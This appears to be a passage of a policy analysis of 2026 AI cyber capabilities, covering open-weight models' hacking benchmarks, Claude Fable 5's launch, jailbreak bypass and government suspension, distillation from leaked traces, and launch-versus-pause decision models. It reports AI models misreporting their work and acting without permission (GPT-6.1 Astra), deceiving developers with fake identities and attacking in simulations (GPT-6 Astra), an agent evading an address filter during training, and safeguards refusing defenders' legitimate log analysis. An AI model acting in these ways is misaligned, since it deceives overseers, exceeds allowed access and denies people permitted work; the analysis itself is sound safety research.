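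AISI gives several reasons for caution. It has only a few simulated networks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or just lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

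The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, which partly makes up for a lower success rate if the failures are due to chance.

### Open-weight models after July

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading hosted models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved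 the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of these flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some tasks in a suite on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closest to Mythos Preview. The company had deliberately trained it to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August Z.ai judged the model dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access, much as Anthropic had done, though for a far shorter time.

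Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results. On CyberGym, a test based on known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 was probably still behind Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws.

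| Model | Appeared in 2026 | Weights public? | The Last Ones | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | No | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| Mythos 5 | June | No | – | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Yes | Step 11 of 32 on average | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | July | Yes | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts; step 17 on average | 32% |
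| GLM-5.3 | August | Yes | – | 54% |

Z.ai supplied the ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, and the two government institutes supplied the others, so the scores may not be exactly comparable.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at the level the best hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that level dates from January or February, before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), dated 29 September, says that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous,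 but Z.ai's own decision to delay the weights suggests that it was worried too.

By Anthropic's estimate, defenders had a little under five months between the announcement and the release of a comparable open-weight model. The best hosted models have improved since. In December, AISI (2026) described a simulated network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run. Defenders who can use such models are still ahead of attackers who depend on open weights.

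### People who got in anyway

On the day Mythos Preview was announced, a small group from a private Discord channel got into it through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access. The group had reportedly used the model continuously, but not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

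None of these reports suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. A thief with the weights could have ended the defenders' head start on the first day. This group apparently did no harm, but a group that intended harm would have had good reason to hide its access. The risk also grows with the number of users. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, each with its own staff and suppliers.

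### What defenders did with the time

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the June expansion they had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

Repairs took longer. On the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic's researchers had found. That was only weeks into the search, so the share has presumably risen since. The figure also excludes any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Google found and repaired in their own products.

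Anthropic's own checks caused part of the delay. Carlini and colleagues explain that professionals check the most serious reports by hand before the company sends them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In a sample of 198 reports, the professionals' severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases. Anthropic could therefore relax the checks with fairly little loss of accuracy, but maintainers would then have even more reports waiting.

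An early-access programme aimed only at finding flaws can leave defenders with a long list of unrepaired ones. Repair is the slower part of the job, and money for maintainers' time would have addressed it. Anthropic donated $4 million, a small fraction of what it offered in free use of the model, although Mythos Preview can also help write repairs. The order of repairs also matters, because fixing 100 of the most dangerous flaws could do more good than fixing 1,000 chosen at random.

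In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, with three levels of access depending on their work. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month.

### What attackers did

Counts of recorded flaws, like those Epoch AI used, do not show how many of the flaws attackers exploited. The share exploited can also be misleading.

Suppose the number of recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000, even though the share is unchanged. If the extra flaws had all been obscure ones that no attacker wanted to use, the share would have fallen to 0.5%.

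Even the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, and only attacks that somebody noticed can be included. The number also does not distinguish attackers who used AI from those who read about a newly published flaw and wrote the attack themselves.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign of damage. He expected security incidents to increase faster, but he did not expect a sudden change in the kind of risk.

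A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October", and then billions of dollars were stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox, for instance, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

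Neither the flaws nor the theft is good evidence that GLM-5.3 itself did damage. Disclosing a critical flaw is often how defenders get it repaired. Lambert notes that thieves were hacking cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed, so the Binance theft is a poor sign of new harm.

Another weakness of Lambert's comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived in late August, after companies had spent months repairing software and preparing for such a model. In April, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were unpatched, and attackers with its weights could have begun searching for the same ones immediately. A quiet September could mean that the danger was never very great, or that the preparation worked.

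Anthropic could test this by comparing the flaws it has reported to maintainers with those that attackers have used. If attackers rarely exploited even the unrepaired flaws, they either had not found them or had easier targets, and the early access prevented less harm than Anthropic hoped. If attackers began exploiting many of the unrepaired flaws after August but could no longer use the repaired ones, the delay probably protected people, and faster repairs would have protected more.

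## Claude Fable 5: launched, suspended and restored

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Three days later, a US government order led the company to switch it off for everyone, and access returned on 1 July. In the meantime, people who had used the model published records of its work and trained other models on them.

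### Three days online

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders.

Fable 5's main protection against hackers was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches only harmless tasks. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of forbidden tasks. None had found one, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily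 Suspends Claude Fable 5*.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

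At 1 p.m. the next day, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

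On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so only the guardrails kept the public from Mythos's full hacking ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

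A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company replied that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given no details in their first call. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic argued that the bypass was too minor to justify withdrawing the model.

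In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before Congress. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that the department's testing centre, CAISI, does such assessments. Members of Congress had asked for the decision's technical basis a month earlier, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from the evaluation.

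The bypass affected only Fable 5's safeguards, so it doesn't explain why the government also stopped Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The government may have done so because it distrusted the partner list. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list the administration had already approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

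The government also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that nobody had explained what evidence supported this, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised it.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously treated remote use of software as outside export control, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give it the power to control such use.

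### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified them. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so even a perfectly enforced export control could not have kept this ability out of China.

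Anthropic had a stake in this result, but it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report.

Sacks's argument doesn't depend on what the researchers obtained, however. A minor bypass might be a sign that a serious one exists. How strong a sign it is depends on how often minor bypasses turn up anyway. Suppose officials thought before the launch that the safeguards had a 10% chance of containing a serious hole. If they did, testers would certainly find a minor bypass within days. If they didn't, testers would still find one 90% of the time, since experts agree that every current model has some. After a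 report of a minor bypass, the chance of a serious hole is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%

So the report should hardly have changed anyone's mind. The UK institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak was a better reason to worry, but testers knew about it before the launch. A 10% risk may well be too high for a model this capable, but that would have been a reason to object before 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times without hearing an objection.

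On the public evidence, the bypass did not justify keeping both models offline for 18 days. A pause of a day or two while specialists checked Amazon's report would have been much easier to defend. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access itself.

### The logs that users kept

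Programmers who used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had logs of their sessions on their own computers. These logs, or traces, record what the user asked, which tools the model used and what it answered. Anthropic could not delete them, and some users uploaded theirs to Hugging Face.

The best-known collection is Glint Research's *Fable-5-traces* (2026), which has 4,665 examples from 60 sessions. Each example covers a single step and contains the conversation so far, some reasoning and the model's next action. In 81% of them the model used a tool, most often to run a command or edit a file.

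*fable5*, a late-June listing by owj0421, showed about 38,200 downloads of the Glint collection and 12,100 of another with just 63 traces. These aren't numbers of people, because a program can download the same files repeatedly. They also leave out copies uploaded by others. Glint Research had trouble controlling such copies within weeks of publishing another company's model outputs. In *Glint Research*, a request posted by CompactAI, the group asked someone who had uploaded an identical copy to delete it or credit the original.

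Most of the examples come from one developer's work over about a week. They cover web pages, a multiplayer shooting game, a fluid simulation and scripts for training small models. The clearest security problem was that the logs accidentally included working access keys to another AI company's service. Someone preparing the logs for training found the keys 204 times and removed them.

### How a model learns from traces

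Training on such logs is a form of distillation, the method Stanford had used to make Alpaca. The model in training, called the student, reads the start of an example and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. It does this by reducing a number called the loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

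Each p is the probability the student gave to one of the n tokens the teacher wrote. The loss would be 0.69 if the student gave every token a probability of 50%, and 0 if it gave every token 100%.

A low loss means that the student writes what the teacher would have written, but the student still may not be able to do the teacher's job. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) treats traces as evidence of competence rather than competence itself. In its example, a coding model changes too much of a program, detects the mistake and makes a smaller repair. The log contains a useful general lesson, along with file names and other details that matter only to that program. A student trained on the log learns both unless someone filters it first.

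Traces can still transfer a lot of capability. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on traces from three commercial models. Its score on primary-school mathematics problems rose from under 1% to 52–55%. When it was trained only on questions and final answers, it scored 3%. The traces helped much less on harder problems, where the model scored 12–16% with them and 11% without.

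*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a better result from fewer examples than Glint Research published. Researchers used 2,322 traces to train a 9-billion-parameter model to use websites better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. But each trace was a whole attempt at a task, and the researchers had filtered the traces carefully. The Glint collection has 4,665 steps from only 60 sessions, and many of the steps come from the same few projects.

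The collection also lacks Fable 5's raw reasoning, which would be the most useful part for training. Anthropic never sends it to users, who get only a summary or nothing. Glint Research added the readable reasoning afterwards, according to *fable sft combined v2*, a later dataset that includes the collection's examples. A student model trained on the collection therefore learns Fable 5's actions with explanations that are probably not Fable 5's own.

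Imitating a stronger model can make a student model worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* describes experiments that trained open models on other models' answers to ordinary chat questions. Qwen models often got worse at difficult mathematics, even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The researchers think the students had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used badly. A little further training on a student's own earlier answers usually restored most of its ability.

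### The models trained on Fable 5's traces

A developer called lordx64 had a model ready on 15 June, three days after the suspension. Its description survives in *Qwable-v1*, a copy posted by BOOOMJIAO. *Qwable-v2*, by lordx64, describes a successor, and *Parable-Qwen3-4B-Claude-Fable-5*, by AnkitAI, documents a smaller model.

| Model | Parameters | Training examples | Time and cost | Reported result |
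|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwable-v1 | 35 billion | 4,659 from Fable 5 | 14 hours, about $70 | Produced a patch in 109 of 254 valid attempts at real software bugs |
| Qwable-v2 | 35 billion | 9,842 from Fable 5 | 37.5 hours, about $190 | Used the correct tool names in a spot check; benchmarks pending |
| Parable | 4 billion | About 4,400 from Fable 5, plus logs from GPT-5.5 | – | Answered 23 of 34 prompts correctly |

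Qwable-v1 learned the layout of Fable 5's tool commands but made up names for the tools. In the 145 attempts where it produced no patch, it stopped partway through a command. lordx64 had not yet tested whether any of the 109 patches worked. The model's reasoning ability came from earlier training on traces from Claude Opus 4.7, and lordx64 warned users not to expect better reasoning from the Fable 5 data.

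AnkitAI compared Parable with the original Qwen model on examples that neither had seen. The loss fell from 1.888 to 0.996, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 15% to 37%. That is a large improvement in imitation, but the 34 prompts are closer to a test of real work. Parable got 23 right and two wrong, and ran out of space on the other nine before it finished reasoning. AnkitAI reports no score for the original model on these prompts, so the results can't show whether the training helped.

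Another developer trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ten traces, five of them from Fable 5, in about three minutes. The release had a polished description and a name that suggested serious work. The developer then explained that the release was meant to show how little it takes to make a model look credible, and that ten examples had probably changed the model's behaviour only slightly. They deliberately published no benchmark scores and told people to test any such model themselves.

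A serious competitor would need far more data. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert writes that datasets for this stage of training typically contain around a million prompts, and that much more work follows. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 because they were too far along by June, but it could help later models.

Three days would have been enough to collect a million examples, though, if a company had its prompts ready and sent about four a second. A million examples as long as Glint's would have cost roughly $60,000 at Fable 5's list prices. Anthropic might have noticed the traffic, and Lambert says such data is very hard to train on without the model's reasoning. But the public collections show only what people chose to share, so they can't rule out a large private one.

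### What remained and how dangerous it was

There is no sign that anyone copied the model's weights, which were the most dangerous thing Anthropic had. The suspension therefore stopped all new use of the model, including any hacking that a better bypass might have allowed.

The published traces add little to what attackers could already do. They are mostly ordinary programming sessions, and users recorded them while Fable 5's classifiers were blocking most security work. The small models that developers trained on the traces are also much weaker than the open-weight models available at the time.

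The three days did not reveal a new possibility either, since the April announcement had already done that. The launch probably convinced some remaining doubters. The suspension was itself an attention hazard and may have convinced more. The publicity also revealed that a bypass existed and roughly what kind it was.

Some users may have obtained more harmful material from Fable 5 without disclosing it. Anthropic is best placed to find out, because it kept all prompts and answers for 30 days. Microsoft had stopped its own staff from choosing Fable 5 in an internal tool because of this retention rule, but without the logs Anthropic could not have searched past conversations for other uses of the bypass.

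### A new filter and a severity scale

During the suspension, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI evaluated both the new safeguards and the ones Fable 5 had at launch, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, measured the effect. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on its software engineering test in June, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% in July. If the July score has a similar margin, the drop is unlikely to be chance. Nearly all of it came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software, where the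 score fell from about 70% to 50%. Scores for building and connecting systems fell by two points, and those for office work barely changed.

This is a lot to give up to block one minor technique. When the classifier stops a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The classifier may still widen the safety margin against undiscovered bypasses, but it does very little about the one that caused the suspension.

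Anthropic also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
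- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

The proposal did not specify how to combine the scores, and the choice of method can greatly change the result. On Anthropic's evidence, if each criterion ran from 0 to 3, Amazon's bypass might score 0 for capability gain and 1 for breadth, but 3 for both ease and discoverability because it involved fairly ordinary requests. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying makes more sense here, since easy access to something everyone already has is not a new danger. It would also be better for CAISI or another outside body to do the scoring, because developers have a reason to rate bypasses of their own models as minor.

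Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious bypasses. It also set up a programme for researchers to report bypasses and began building a team to monitor reports around the clock. It could have done all of this while Fable 5 stayed online, and the suspension mainly gave both sides a reason to agree quickly.

### What the suspension cost

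Defenders lost Mythos 5 the same evening everyone else lost Fable 5. Some got it back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for many of its partners in the United States and abroad. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". Attackers who used other models lost nothing, but if defenders had nothing equally good to use instead, two weeks without Mythos 5 used up about a tenth of their nearly five-month head start over comparable open-weight models.

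Businesses had less than a day's warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for programs that sent requests to the models indirectly, especially any that switched to the newest model automatically. Many companies could go back to Opus 4.8, which was still available.

Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion said in its complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, that each day without the model "erodes the company's ability to survive". That is probably an exaggeration, because Legion had used Fable 5 for about three days at most and its competitors lost it at the same time. A longer-established product would have been much harder to replace.

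Many contracts also didn't provide for a suspension of this length. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that customers usually get credits for a short outage and can cancel after a very long one, but the 18-day suspension was neither. The law firm recommends that contracts cover government shutdowns explicitly, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

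Nolan quotes British and French politicians who said after the suspension that their countries depended on technology that another state could switch off overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called it a "wake-up call". Restoring Fable 5 could not undo that impression, which gives other countries a reason to build or buy models that the United States can't withdraw.

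AI companies may have become more cautious too. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage them from being open with the government about their models. Companies that test each other's products could also become less open with each other, now that one report to officials has led to a competitor's or partner's model being taken off the market. If fewer people report bypasses, developers will find out about them later, possibly from an attack.

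## When launching with a plan to pause makes sense

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the decision to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, while an owner who waits can still build next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting therefore has extra value, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk, because the owner can still act on new information. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

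In practice, a developer can undo only part of a model launch. A plan to launch and pause if necessary relies on being able to undo the launch, so the case for launching depends on how large that part is.

### Launching compared with testing first

Suppose a company can launch a capability now, or test it for one period and then launch it if the tests find no serious harm. Let b be the benefit people get from one period of use, q the chance that the capability proves harmful, H the harm it would do if the company never withdrew it, and r the share of that harm a withdrawal removes.

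If the company launches now, people gain b, but with probability q the company has to withdraw the capability, and (1 − r)H of the harm remains. If it tests first, people lose b and avoid the harm. After that period the two choices lead to the same place. Launching now is therefore better if

b > q × (1 − r) × H

Suppose b = 10, q = 0.1 and H = 500. If a withdrawal removes 90% of the harm, the expected remaining harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5, which is less than b, so the company should launch. If it removes only half, the expected remaining harm is 25, and the company should wait. The company breaks even when a withdrawal removes 80% of the harm (r = 0.8).

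The value of r depends on how fast the provider acts and on what people keep. Suppose the harm would build up steadily over a time T, the provider withdraws the capability after a time t, and a share k of the later harm happens anyway because people kept copies, outputs or methods. Then

r = (1 − t/T) × (1 − k)

If the harm would have lasted a year and k is 0.1, a provider that withdraws a hosted model after two weeks gets r ≈ 0.87, which is enough to justify the launch in the example. If the provider needs three months to notice the problem, r falls to about 0.68, and it should have tested first. For open weights, k might be 0.9, and r would be only about 0.1 even if the provider withdrew the model after two weeks. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 after a day, but copies still circulated.

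Some harms don't build up steadily. If one user could do most of the damage on the first day, for example by making a pathogen, r is close to zero however quickly the provider reacts.

### When tests miss the harm

The calculation assumes that testing reveals the harm. OpenAI has argued for years that testing often doesn't, because a developer can't foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It concludes that developers should release models gradually and learn from real use, which also gives society time to adapt. Its GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports the claim about testing, since OpenAI reversed the update only after it had reached users.

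Let d be the chance that the tests catch the harm. Waiting then helps only in those cases, so launching now is better if

b > q × d × (1 − r) × H

With r at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the company should wait only if its tests catch more than 40% of serious harms. If they catch 30%, waiting prevents an expected 7.5 units of harm but gives up 10 units of benefit. OpenAI is right that a delay spent on poor tests achieves little.

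But poor tests don't make a launch safe. If the company waits, it faces the same harm one period later, and if withdrawing the capability can't remove much of that harm either, the company should ask whether to launch at all. The two formulas above don't cover that question because they only compare launching now with launching later.

### Whom a delay holds back

A delay affects three groups differently in Commey's model of withholding, which also helped to explain how quickly rivals catch up. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model, distil it or buy a substitute. Opportunists use whatever is easily available. Defenders are spread across many organisations, often with little money. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restricting a model gives those attackers an advantage.

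Someone who finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year has a probability of e^(−λt) of still lacking one after t years. If full access to the restricted model counts as 1, that probability is roughly how much they would gain from access at that point. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, access would add 0.39 to the attackers' ability and 0.50 to the defenders'. Opportunists, who have almost no other route, would gain nearly 1.

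These figures depend heavily on how quickly each side finds substitutes. If defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 per year and attackers at 0.2, access adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders.

An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. An autonomous agent broke into the company's systems, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own internal research models, which was running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, commercial models with their safeguards on refused because the records contained real attack commands, so staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Nobody has measured how often safeguards block defenders in this way, but a company that plans to restrict or suspend a model should ask what defenders will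 use instead.

A pause can still be worthwhile if defenders finish their repairs during it. Let μ be the rate at which they put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. Commey gives the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win the race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

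In Commey's example, defenders are slow (μ = 0.5), attackers are fast (λ = 4) and the window lasts a year, which gives the defenders about an 11% chance of success. A second year would add only about 0.1 of a percentage point, because by then the attackers have almost certainly found a substitute. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance to about 20%, so paying for more people to write and install repairs would do far more good here than a longer delay.

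We can use the same formula to estimate roughly what a short pause can do. Users of Claude Fable 5 waited 19 days to get it back. Commey's baseline rate for defenders is 2.5 per year, which means they take just under five months on average to finish. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, and the midpoint of 5.5 months would correspond to a catch-up rate of 2.18 per year. With these numbers, defenders have about a 12% chance of finishing during a 19-day pause. They would need about three and a half months for a 40% chance.

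This is an illustration, not an estimate for Fable 5. Commey stresses that the lag between two models' release dates isn't the time an attacker needs to get a model and use it. A criminal may lack the hardware to run an open-weight model, or may have stolen access to a closed one months earlier. The 12% may also overstate the suspension's benefit, since the suspension took Claude Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were supposed to be making the repairs.

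Commey also used 2,048 combinations of assumptions to compare four policies, from permanent restriction to open release with minimal safeguards. Permanent restriction was best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs varied a little and in 32.3% when they varied a lot. The model is therefore more useful for showing which numbers a company needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

### Stopping before release

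A company can also stop a model before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises the reasons Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave *The Wall Street Journal* for the cancellation. The model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist through difficulty.

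Once the tests had found these faults, the chance that the model would prove harmful rose from about 0.1 to close to 1. With b and H as before, a launch would then be worthwhile only if a withdrawal removed more than 98% of the harm. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by waiting. Its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for later versions. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

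Because the release was cancelled, outsiders had no saved answers, logs or copied workflows from GPT-6.1. They learned that the model existed and roughly what was wrong with it, which is of little use to an attacker. But the cancellation did not affect the model people were already using. On the same day, according to Jackson, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it described as real.

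Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because a company that holds back its best model loses money and customers. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic when they heard the news. Commey's model accounts for this problem by letting a laboratory count its own profit and only part of the harm. Suppose one period of sales is worth 10 to the company, but it bears only a fifth of the harm. In the earlier example with r at 0.5, the expected harm to everyone is 25, so the company ought to wait. But its share of that harm is only 5, so it profits by launching. Competition makes this worse, because the company also loses customers to rivals, which hardly hurts society.

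A model can also do damage before release. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

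The public lost no product during those 11 days, so the pause disrupted other people much less than the suspension of Fable 5 did. It also had a clear condition for ending. But it couldn't reverse anything the agent had already done on the internet. When a model acts by itself, the consequences of its actions can begin to escape the developer's control during training, well before launch.

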